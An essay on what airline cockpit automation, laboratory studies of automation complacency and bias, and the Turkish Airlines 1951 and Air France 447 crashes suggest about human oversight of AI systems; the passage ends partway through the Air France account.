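# What airline autopilot practice suggests for human oversight of AI: cross-checking, manual flying and two-pilot crews

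## How airliners are automated and what pilots are taught to do about it

In human oversight of AI, people watch an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. For example, a doctor reviews a computer's reading of a scan, or a programmer approves a coding agent's commands. Airlines have had a version of this for decades. Airline pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of the flight, usually takeoff and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory document from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For the rest of the flight they supervise equipment. Regulators, manufacturers and pilots have developed working rules for that job, many of them after accidents.

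### The equipment and its modes

The first autopilot was Lawrence Sperry's 1912 gyroscope, which held heading and altitude. Wang's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* contrasts it with today's systems, which can follow a path in three dimensions, manage engine power and land the aircraft.

Four parts of an airliner's automation are relevant here. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to steer the aircraft and raise or lower its nose. The autothrottle sets engine power. The flight director displays which control inputs to make, usually with a pair of bars over the artificial horizon. A pilot can follow the bars by hand, or the autopilot can carry out the same commands. The flight management computer holds the route and the aircraft's performance data, and calculates speeds, fuel use and where to start the descent.

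Pilots instruct this equipment in two main ways. They can turn a knob on a panel below the windscreen, and the aircraft responds at once, or they can type into the flight management computer, which takes longer and makes them look down. *Automated Cockpit Guidelines (OGHFA BN)*, a guide for airline crews, assigns short-term changes to the panel and long-term ones to the computer.

A mode is the rule that the autopilot or autothrottle is following. For example, a pilot can descend in vertical-speed mode, in which the autopilot holds a chosen rate, say 1,500 feet a minute, while the autothrottle adjusts power to keep the speed. In another common descent mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot keeps the speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the rate of descent is whatever results. A pilot who is mistaken about which mode is active will expect the wrong behaviour from an aircraft that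 is working correctly.

Modes can also change without anyone touching a control. A mode is either engaged, meaning it is controlling the aircraft now, or armed, meaning it will take over when a condition is met, such as reaching a selected altitude. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations at the top of each pilot's main display, shows both kinds. Airbus (2022) advises crews to watch the controls and displays closely enough to predict the next mode change.

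### One descent, step by step

The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines two roles. At any moment, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the path of the aircraft, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The roles don't depend on rank, and the captain and first officer can exchange them. The pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on. The second pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying", but the FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003) preferred "pilot monitoring" because the old term missed that pilot's vital work as a monitor.

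An airliner at 36,000 feet might have to cross a waypoint, a named position on its route, at 6,000 feet. The flight management computer places the start of the descent 95 nautical miles before the waypoint. The crew can check that figure in their heads. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet, so losing 30,000 feet takes 90 miles. Slowing down takes a few miles more, so 95 is believable.

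Suppose someone typed 16,000 feet instead of 6,000. The computer would allow for a loss of only 20,000 feet and put the start of descent about 65 miles out. No alarm would sound, because the arithmetic is correct for the altitude entered. The mental sum would reveal the error immediately, provided the pilot takes the 6,000 feet from the chart or the air traffic controller's instruction. A pilot who read the altitude from the computer's page would repeat the mistake, and the two results would agree.

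The FAA calls such sums reasonableness checks. It wants them to be easy and to catch gross errors before the crew acts on them. Such errors are common enough to justify the checks. The FAA cites a report by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which pilots failed to notice 44 percent of a sample of errors in entering data or using the systems.

When the controller clears the descent, the pilot flying sets the new altitude on the panel and says it aloud. The pilot monitoring checks the display against the clearance and confirms the altitude aloud. The crew follows a similar order when typing a change into the computer. In one scheme the FAA describes, they confirm the entry with each other, activate it, monitor the result and intervene if the aircraft does something else. For large route changes, the Flight Safety Foundation (2000) assigns the typing to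 the pilot who is not flying. The pilot flying then hands over control before checking the entry, so that one of them is always looking up.

Both pilots then know what should happen next. The annunciator should show the descent mode, the power should fall towards idle and the altimeter reading should start to drop. At 21,000 feet, with half the height lost, a little more than 45 miles should remain. Monitoring in this sense means making small predictions and checking them against what the aircraft does. The ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, holds that calling out a mode matters less than understanding what the mode will do. The FAA adds that when crews have to announce every mode change, they tend to drop the announcements as work piles up, which is when they need them most.

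If the pilot flying lets the aircraft drift off its path, the pilot monitoring first states the deviation, then suggests a correction and finally takes the controls. Airlines can define in advance when the pilot monitoring should take over, for instance after two challenges without a response. With such a rule, a junior pilot doesn't have to decide in the moment whether contradicting a captain is justified.

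### Reducing automation, and doubting it

Suppose the aircraft reaches the calculated point and stays level. It keeps moving while the crew try to work out why. The Flight Safety Foundation advises crews who are short of time to switch immediately from the flight computer's guidance to modes they select themselves, or to fly by hand. In this case the pilot flying might select vertical speed and, if that also failed, disconnect the autopilot. Each step leaves the crew with less automation to understand. The A320 Podcast (2016), made for pilots of that Airbus type, lists the same idea among the manufacturer's "golden rules" and says that flying with all the automation off is "a perfectly acceptable option".

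The rule has limits. The FAA objects to treating automation as a series of fixed levels, since pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director on and off in many combinations. It also describes a case in which a surprised pilot should leave the equipment alone. An aircraft on approach sinks slightly and loses speed, wind-shear warnings sound, and the guidance abruptly but correctly switches to an escape manoeuvre. Crews therefore need to understand the equipment well enough to tell a fault from a proper response to something they had not yet noticed. Hand-flying, the last step down, is also only as safe as the pilot's skill at it, which is one reason the FAA wants airlines to let crews practise it on ordinary flights.

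Many pilots also deliberately distrust the automation. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one major airline, all with experience of highly automated aircraft. One treated the automation "like a bad copilot" while it was changing modes. Another always assumed that it would fail to level off at the selected altitude. Several spoke each mode aloud to keep their attention on it, and 85.3 percent of the sample reported flying by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. These are self-reports, and Bhana did not measure whether the distrustful pilots caught more errors. One respondent complained that most colleagues did not back up the automation with the basic instruments.

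Some respondents disconnected the autopilot when programming it became too much work. For an experienced pilot, hand-flying is largely automatic, while interpreting the autopilot's modes takes conscious thought. However, a 1981 simulator study by Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit. Which choice reduces workload seems to depend on whether the work comes from the flight or from the equipment.

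### Two early warnings

Much of this was in dispute before computer-equipped cockpits became normal. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many of the crew's tasks, so the question was now whether designers should. They saw some reason to believe that cockpit automation had already gone too far. One of their cases was an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami in December 1972. Its crew were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. A chime warned of the loss of altitude, but the aircraft descended slowly into the ground with its instruments working.

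They turned such cases into research questions. Does a person detect failures better or worse when only watching than when controlling? How long does someone who has been watching need to warm up before taking over? How fast do manual skills fade, and how much practice prevents it? Why do crews ignore alarms, and when do they start to rely on an alarm that was meant as a backup? They also guessed that equipment of intermediate reliability may be the most dangerous. Operators expect trouble from equipment that often fails, and very reliable equipment seldom requires them to step in. Equipment in between may work well enough that operators trust it, yet still fail too often for that trust to be safe.

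Wiener and Curry wanted researchers to study monitoring that involves reasoning, since most laboratory work had tested whether people notice a light. In their example, an aircraft 100 miles from its destination flies at 200 miles an hour and burns 100 gallons an hour, so it needs 50 gallons but has only 40. The pilot can find the shortage only by combining several readings.

Wiener and Curry also distinguished automating the control of a system from automating the monitoring of it, which people often confuse. Pilots monitor the computer when it controls the aircraft, but a computer can also monitor the pilots, as the ground proximity warning system does when it sounds an alarm because an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground. Wiener and Curry credited this system with a dramatic fall in crashes into the ground after the United States required it in 1974, even though pilots resented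 its false alarms. Forty-five years later Wang, an executive at a company that builds autonomous aircraft, presented a lightly revised list of their 1980 questions as ones that manufacturers and airlines still need to ask about each new system.

The best-known argument in this field came three years after the NASA report, in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but takes some examples from cockpits. She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary and often hard set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

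Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may control the plant like a novice, overcorrecting and then being unable to tell whether the plant or the correction is at fault. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a feel for its present state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is wrong, when the operator needs more skill than usual. She also worried that the first people to supervise automated plants, who had once run them by hand, would be succeeded by people without that experience.

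Monitoring the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cites wartime and postwar vigilance research that found even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The harder problem is that if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since the supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

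She recommended that operators take some hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. She also recommended teaching them general strategies, because no one can rehearse an unknown fault, and designing automation to fail conspicuously. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she would have the process shut itself down, but an aircraft in flight can't do that. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training the people who stand by.

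Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and does not measure how large these effects are or how often they cause harm. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review based on case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### From the autopilot to the AI "co-pilot"

Generative AI brought the comparison with aviation to office work, largely through the word "co-pilot". In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz defend it as a useful name for an AI assistant because it implies that the person is in command. The co-pilot helps, keeps watch and takes over tasks when asked, while the pilot makes the decisions and is responsible for the result. Drawing on Bainbridge and on Wiener and Curry, they warn that people can be poor at monitoring automation, find it hard to take over from it,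 lose their skills and trust it too much. They also suggest that in some work the AI should monitor the person, as a spelling checker does, an idea Wiener and Curry would have recognised.

The metaphor fits some uses better than others. A person who writes while an AI system suggests corrections is in effect the pilot flying. But when an AI agent carries out a long task and a person looks on, the person is called the pilot but does the job of pilot monitoring, with all the difficulties that Bainbridge described. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a series of blog posts, applies her paper to this arrangement. Another post, *Lessons from Aviation* (2026), recommends pilots' habits to people who use AI: scepticism, cross-checking, regular time without the automation and a second pilot.

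Sellen and Horvitz concede that human oversight does not improve every outcome, since machines can be more accurate at some kinds of prediction and diagnosis. They defend it partly on grounds of accountability. Discussions of AI safety raise a related point, called "the autopilot problem". Any plan that relies on a human to control an advanced AI system has to allow for an overseer who has grown trusting and out of practice. One reply is that the loss of skill stops mattering once the machine handles everything a trained person could. On that view, the danger lasts only while the machine still fails in ways a practised person could correct, and its seriousness depends on how long that period is.

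## Laboratory tests of how people monitor automation

Accident investigators blamed "complacency" long before anyone measured it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes a NASA coding manual from the 1970s that defined it as self-satisfaction that can make someone less vigilant because they assume, without justification, that the system is in good order. An analyst who applies that definition has to guess what a pilot felt and decide in hindsight whether the assumption was justified. Experimenters could avoid this guesswork by making equipment fail on a schedule and counting the failures that people caught.

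### An early test that found little

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested this for the FAA, which was planning to give air traffic controllers computer aids. For two hours, forty students watched a simulated radar screen showing 16 aircraft on two flight paths. They had to find pairs at the same altitude on the same path. A computer pointed out these pairs to half of the students, but the experimenters warned them that it would miss a few. It missed two per person, one early in the session and one near the end.

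Aided students found 35 of the 40 pairs that the computer missed, and unaided students found 36 of the same 40. The researchers had expected the aided students to stop searching and so miss more of these pairs. The aid slowed students down at first. They took 28 seconds on average to find the first missed pair, compared with 14 seconds without the aid. By the end the times were 26 and 24 seconds, mainly because the unaided students had become slower.

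Two failures per person is a small sample, and the result can't rule out a moderate effect. These students also had only one screen to watch, which proved important.

### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants had three tasks: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks to hold a set level, and supervising an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges.

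The 1992 report describes the same design with 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and in each one a gauge pointer drifted away from its normal position. When the automation caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to focus on the other two tasks, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

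For some participants the automation's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For the others it alternated between these two levels from block to block. In the 1993 paper, people caught 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures in both conditions. That fits Thackray and Touchstone's result, since their students had nothing else to do.

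The effect was large enough for a less reliable monitor to give a better combined result. At the reliability levels in the 1992 report, the better constant monitor misses two faults in ten minutes. If the person catches a third of those, about 1.3 go undetected. The alternating monitor misses 4.5 on average, but if the person catches 82 percent of those, only 0.8 go undetected. This doesn't justify making equipment erratic, because a monitor that caught 99 percent of faults would miss fewer than either combination, even if the person caught none. The value of the human check depends on how often the machine fails and how much attention the person still pays to it.

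The two constant-reliability groups did not differ significantly, although people with the less reliable monitor had seven failures to catch in each block and people with the more reliable one had two. Wiener and Curry had guessed that equipment of intermediate reliability would be the most dangerous. This experiment did not support that idea, at least between 56 and 88 percent reliability. The 1992 report's explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. Changing reliability would prevent the view from becoming fixed.

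In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched off the automation but kept the task. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved but still did worse than the other group, because their habit of not looking persisted.

All these monitors failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than airline equipment does. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once. About half of the participants who were doing several tasks noticed the failure.

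### Errors with and without an aid

None of these multitask experiments shows whether people would be better off without the automation. Testing that requires giving the same events to people who have no aid. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka did this with 80 students, half of whom had a computer aid.

The students kept a target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press particular buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. The eight trials included 100 such events. The aid announced events and recommended what to do. It handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always right.

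The aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while the unaided group missed 0.18 of the same six. Missing a problem because the aid did not announce it is called an omission error. The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions even though the correct reading was on the screen. Only one student made no commission errors, and almost a quarter made all six.

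The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not list the unaided score on the last six events, but it can be calculated by subtraction.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65 percent, but the group missed an average of 2.44 events, which makes its accuracy 59 percent. The 59 percent must be right, because the parts add up to the published total only with that figure. The 65 percent was probably confused with the share of wrong instructions that students followed, which was also 65 percent.

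*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the published version of the study, leads its abstract with the finding that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events the aid got wrong, but it does not show that the aid raised the total score.

A machine that carried out every instruction from the aid would have scored 88. The students, who had accurate gauges in front of them, scored 88.67, so having them check the aid added less than one point. They correctly handled between five and six of the 12 events that the aid got wrong, but made mistakes on about five of the 88 that it got right. They would have scored about 95 if they had done as well as they did on those 88 events and read the gauges as carefully as the unaided group on the other 12.

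### When an imperfect aid is worth having

Skitka's results give a rough estimate of how good an aid has to be. The aid added 11.18 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly, or about 0.13 per event. It reduced correct responses by 6.19 on the 12 events it got wrong, or about 0.52 per event. One failure therefore cancelled the benefit of about four correct announcements.

If g is the gain per event when the aid is right, l the loss per event when it is wrong, and f the share of events it gets wrong, the aid is worth having when

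f < g / (g + l)

Here the right-hand side is about 0.20, so the aid would have stopped helping once it got more than a fifth of events wrong. That limit depends on how the aid fails. It would be about 25 percent if the aid's only fault were silence, and about 16 percent if the aid only gave wrong instructions, because students followed most of those.

This treats all mistakes as equally costly. If a mistake on an event that the aid gets wrong costs c times as much as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes

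f < g / (g + c × l)

Skitka's aid, which failed on 12 percent of events, stops being beneficial once c exceeds 1.8. If c is 10, an aid has to be right about 97.6 percent of the time to help. An aid can therefore look good on average accuracy and still make a dangerous job more dangerous, if it mostly prevents minor errors and causes serious ones.

One weakness of the estimate is that it assumes people would behave the same way with a better or worse aid. Another is that unaided students got nearly all of the 12 critical events right but only 82 percent of the other 88, partly because any response to the six unannounced events counted, even a wrong one. The calculation may therefore overstate the harm done by the aid, and the true limit could be somewhat above a fifth. The method also applies to a doctor or programmer with an AI adviser, but it requires a comparison group working without the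 adviser and separate results for right and wrong advice.

### Where the attention goes

The usual explanation is that people move their effort to the tasks that seem to need it. Someone tracking a drifting target has to correct it constantly and sees every lapse immediately. Gauges that a machine is looking after nearly always look fine, so someone doing both jobs learns that checking them is usually wasted effort. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners when manual tasks competed with the automated one, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

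This explains omission errors well. People come to treat the aid's announcement as the signal to look, so they don't look when there is no announcement. Commission errors are harder to explain. Someone may follow a wrong instruction because their attention is elsewhere and they never check the gauge, but they may also check it and trust the computer instead, or look at it without taking in what it shows.

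Some direct evidence suggests that automation frees attention for other work. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people tracked the target more accurately when the computer took over the gauges or the fuel, and they monitored the gauges better when it took over the tracking. But Skitka's aided students tracked no better than the unaided ones and found the session just as difficult. They still had to press every button themselves, which may have used up whatever effort the aid saved. In the main 1992 experiment, the people who caught more of the automation's failures did no worse at tracking or fuel management. The scores therefore gave no sign that watching the gauges more closely took attention from those tasks, though some people may just have put in less effort overall.

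The students could also depend on the aid without thinking highly of it. It announced 94 percent of events, but they guessed 81 percent. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka's summary reverses this finding, apparently by treating the estimated failure rate as a measure of reliability.) But the strongest correlation, 0.66, was between commission errors and the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. A person can therefore have a low opinion of an aid and still leave the work to it, which is a reason for caution about the pilots in Bhana's survey who said they distrusted their automation.

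In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and displayed the word "Verify" beside each instruction for half of the participants. Neither step significantly reduced errors, and neither did adding a second crew member. Teaching people about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them did reduce commission errors by about a third, from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but these figures suggest that training can reduce part of it.

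Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. A rule to verify each instruction doesn't prompt a check when the aid gives none. The pilots' habit of working out where the aircraft should be halfway through a descent has an advantage here, because the progress of the flight prompts the check even if the computer raises no alarm.

Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person at intervals, as Bainbridge recommended. The separate 1992 experiment alternated ten minutes of manual control with ten minutes of automation, four times. Participants showed no lasting loss when they took a task back, which partly answers Wiener and Curry's question about how long a watcher needs to warm up. But each group had only six people, and ten minutes is too short to test how skills fade over months. While the automation was running, participants noticed only a quarter to a half of the small irregularities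 the researchers had planted in it.

### The dispute over "complacency"

The most persistent critics accept that people miss failures but object to complacency as the explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion presented as science. They argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts, that no observation can prove them false, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

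The first charge applies to an accident report that attributes a missed warning to complacency and cites the missed warning as proof. The experiments are less circular because they identify conditions that raise or lower the detection rate. They also answer much of the second charge. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that aided students would detect fewer conflicts, and their data contradicted them. Parasuraman and his co-authors then showed that the effect is strong with three tasks and absent with one, which is a specific claim that further experiments could disprove.

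Still, a low detection rate does not prove that someone checked too seldom. In the gauge task, each missed fault stayed visible for ten seconds. Someone who recognised every fault that was showing when they looked would catch a third of the faults by checking the gauges every 30 seconds, and about 83 percent by checking every 12 seconds. These figures are close to the two detection rates in the 1993 paper. Whether checking every 30 seconds is negligent or sensible depends on how much harm comes from missing a fault or neglecting the joystick. The experimenters had told people to concentrate on the other tasks. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who warned that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

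*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard by calculating how often an ideal operator would look at each display. The best strategy turned out to be the same however reliable the automation was. On earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation scored as less efficient monitors, which fits the charge of complacency. But they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The result depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking and to missing a fault. The model is still a better test of complacency than a count of missed faults, because it compares what people did with what they should have done.

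The third criticism, that people apply the idea of complacency too broadly, is the hardest to dismiss. Most of the evidence comes from tests of students or other volunteers who had a few minutes of practice and used equipment that failed far more often than an autopilot does. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts show the same effects, which strengthens the case for applying the results to pilots, but that doesn't justify inferring complacency from one crash.

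In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel's 2004 critique with a survey of experiments on situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They defended those three ideas as measurable and useful, but this did not settle whether complacency is too. The dispute resumed when de Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, cited the 2004 critique as evidence that the field relies on invalid concepts. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accused them of cherry-picking and called the critique "thoroughly debunked".

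In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object more broadly that the field treats people as parts of a work system, an analogy they trace back to Newton's mechanics. A detection rate of 33 percent does sound like a specification for a faulty component, although the same people caught nearly everything when they had one job to do. Anyone who relies on a person to catch a machine's errors still needs to know how many that person will catch in the actual working conditions. In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel proposed studying what people do and making fewer inferences about their state of mind. Counting caught and missed failures does this, whether or not anyone calls the misses complacency.

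## Cross-checking in two crashes: Turkish Airlines 1951 and Air France 447

Two airliners crashed about three months apart in 2009 after sensors gave their automation wrong data. In both cockpits other instruments contradicted the bad readings, and all six pilots were qualified on their aircraft. The automation kept using the wrong reading on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, while on Air France flight 447 it switched itself off and the pilots had to fly by hand.

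### Turkish Airlines 1951: idle power on approach

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the first officer was the pilot flying and was still in training on the airline's routes. The captain was also his instructor, and a third pilot, the "safety pilot", sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

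The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio signal's reflection. The left one supplied the captain's display and the right one the first officer's. The left one began giving wrong readings soon after take-off. During the descent towards Amsterdam it showed minus 8 feet, which set off warnings that the landing gear was not down. The captain remarked "radio altimeter", and the safety pilot later mentioned the failure too, so the crew had identified the faulty instrument, but they did not know that the autothrottle was using it.

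The autothrottle has a mode for the last seconds of a landing. It closes the throttles when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out, and the aircraft is neither levelling off at a selected altitude nor holding one. The autopilot held 2,000 feet until the crew selected a descent, which met the last condition. The throttles closed, and the word RETARD replaced the normal speed mode on both pilots' displays. The right autopilot, which used the correct altimeter, kept following the path to the runway and raised the nose to make up for the falling speed. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes this as the autothrottle and autopilot diverging.

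The table gives Dutch local time. The crew had selected a final speed of 144 knots.

| Time | Height | Airspeed | In the cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | 168 kt | Descent starts, throttles close, RETARD appears |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 kt | Aircraft joins the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 kt | Crew selects full flaps |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 kt | Speed starts to drop below the selected value |
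| 10:25:38 | about 500 ft | 126 kt | Box around the speed turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | about 109 kt | Stall warning shakes the control columns |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The stall warning comes shortly before the stall, while the aircraft can still fly normally. The first officer seems to have reacted at once, pushing the throttles and the control column forward. The captain then took over, and the first officer probably let go. The autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled the throttles back to idle. One pilot disconnected it, but nobody selected full power until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled at 450 feet or less above the ground, and recovery takes 500 to 800 feet. Simulator tests showed that full power immediately after the warning would have saved the flight.

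### Why one altimeter controlled the throttles

The autothrottle used the height from the left altimeter and switched to the right one only if the left one flagged its own reading as invalid. The left altimeter labelled its reading of minus 8 feet as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it. The Dutch Safety Board traces this design to the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's instruments. The pilots' manuals did not mention this arrangement. According to them, when the first officer was flying, the right-hand computer controlled the flight path using the right altimeter. A crew that had read them carefully could reasonably conclude that a fault in the left altimeter did not matter.

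Comparing the two altimeters would have exposed the problem. From 2006 Boeing delivered 737s with software that blocked the landing mode if the two readings differed by more than 20 feet. But it ran only on a newer autothrottle from another manufacturer. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it, and regulators did not make it compulsory even for the aircraft that could. In later tests the comparison did not always prevent the unwanted landing mode.

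Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A pilot can often tell from context, since a reading of 8 feet below the ground must be wrong when the aircraft is at 2,000 feet. Boeing again relied on a single sensor in the 737 MAX, where software that could push the nose down took its data from one angle-of-attack sensor. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

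### The checks that were available

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, 5.5 nautical miles out, which left it about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping radio path down to the runway. The crew had to descend steeply and slow down at the same time, so they wanted idle power. For roughly the first 75 of the 100 seconds before the stall warning, nothing looked wrong because the faulty autothrottle was doing what they expected of a working one.

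Only the annunciator showed the wrong mode by name. Turkish Airlines required its pilots to call out mode changes, but the cockpit recording contains no such calls. Some of the airline's 737 pilots told investigators that they called out the changes, while others said they only checked them, as Boeing's manual specified. Calling out the mode would have helped only if someone had then asked why a landing mode was active at 2,000 feet.

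At 1,000 feet the crew had a check that didn't depend on diagnosing the fault. When flying in cloud, the airline required an approach to be stable by that height, with the flaps set, suitable engine power, the speed within limits and the checklist complete. Otherwise the captain had to abandon the approach and climb away. This approach met none of the four conditions, but the captain called out the height and continued. The Dutch Safety Board cites earlier research in which many crews landed from unstable approaches because they kept judging whether they could still land. A fixed rule is supposed to replace that judgement, and following it here would have prevented the crash even though no one understood the fault.

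Below 1,000 feet, the best clue was that the engines did not increase power. With full flaps on the glide path, they should have done so to hold 144 knots, but they stayed at idle while the nose rose from about 5 degrees to 10. Pilots who have worked out in advance what the engines should do next can notice this, but this crew was busy. The altimeter fault had caused two lights to conflict, so they moved the speed-brake lever in and out of position several times. The captain then read out the landing checklist, which was late, and the first officer had to confirm items. The safety pilot, who was the third pilot, was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. He added little protection because he was working on the same checklist as the others.

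The speed fell from 144 to about 109 knots in 24 seconds, about 1.5 knots a second. At that rate, a pilot who checked the airspeed every ten seconds would have seen it at least 15 knots low before the stall warning. When the captain called "500 feet", the speed was about 125 knots, and the altitude and speed were at nearly the same level on the same display. The display shows speed as a moving strip of numbers, which pilots have to read and compare with a target. On older dials, they could recognise a deviation from the needle's position. The Dutch Safety Board questioned whether visual warnings of low speed were enough, since the flashing amber box had attracted no one's attention in nine seconds.

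As in the laboratory experiments, the pilots missed a signal on a display while they were busy with other work. The recordings can't show how often each pilot looked at the airspeed, or whether someone looked and failed to take it in. Automation complacency is therefore a possible explanation, but the crew's workload alone would be enough to explain the missed signal.

### Air France 447: the speed readings fail

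On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which computers use to calculate the airspeed.

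The captain had left for a scheduled rest at about 02:00 UTC. Two co-pilots were in the seats, and the less experienced one, in the right seat, was the pilot flying. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet with its nose 2.5 degrees above the horizon. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, Airbus's name for the autothrottle. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the standby instrument soon showed a similar fall. The flight recorder did not store the speed on the right display, in front of the pilot flying, so investigators could reconstruct it only in part.

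The computers use airspeed to correct the altitude reading, so the bad pressure readings also affected the main altimeters, which could show a false loss of 300 to 350 feet, along with a false descent. That may have encouraged the pilot flying to pull back, though the BEA's reconstruction of the instruments cannot show what he was reacting to. The aircraft was also rolling to the right, and he made large sideways inputs to correct it. Within about ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees.

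The pilot monitoring recognised part of the problem early. At 02:10:16 he said they had lost the speeds. He noted that the flight controls had changed to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. He then read out warning messages in no clear order and repeatedly told the pilot flying to descend. The nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

The left speed reading became valid again after 29 seconds, showing 223 knots, about 50 less than before the autopilot disconnected. At 02:10:51 a continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying selected full power and pulled back again. About 15 seconds later the speeds on both pilots' displays and the standby instrument agreed, at 185 knots. The readings stayed consistent until the aircraft was deep in the stall, but the crew apparently did not trust them.

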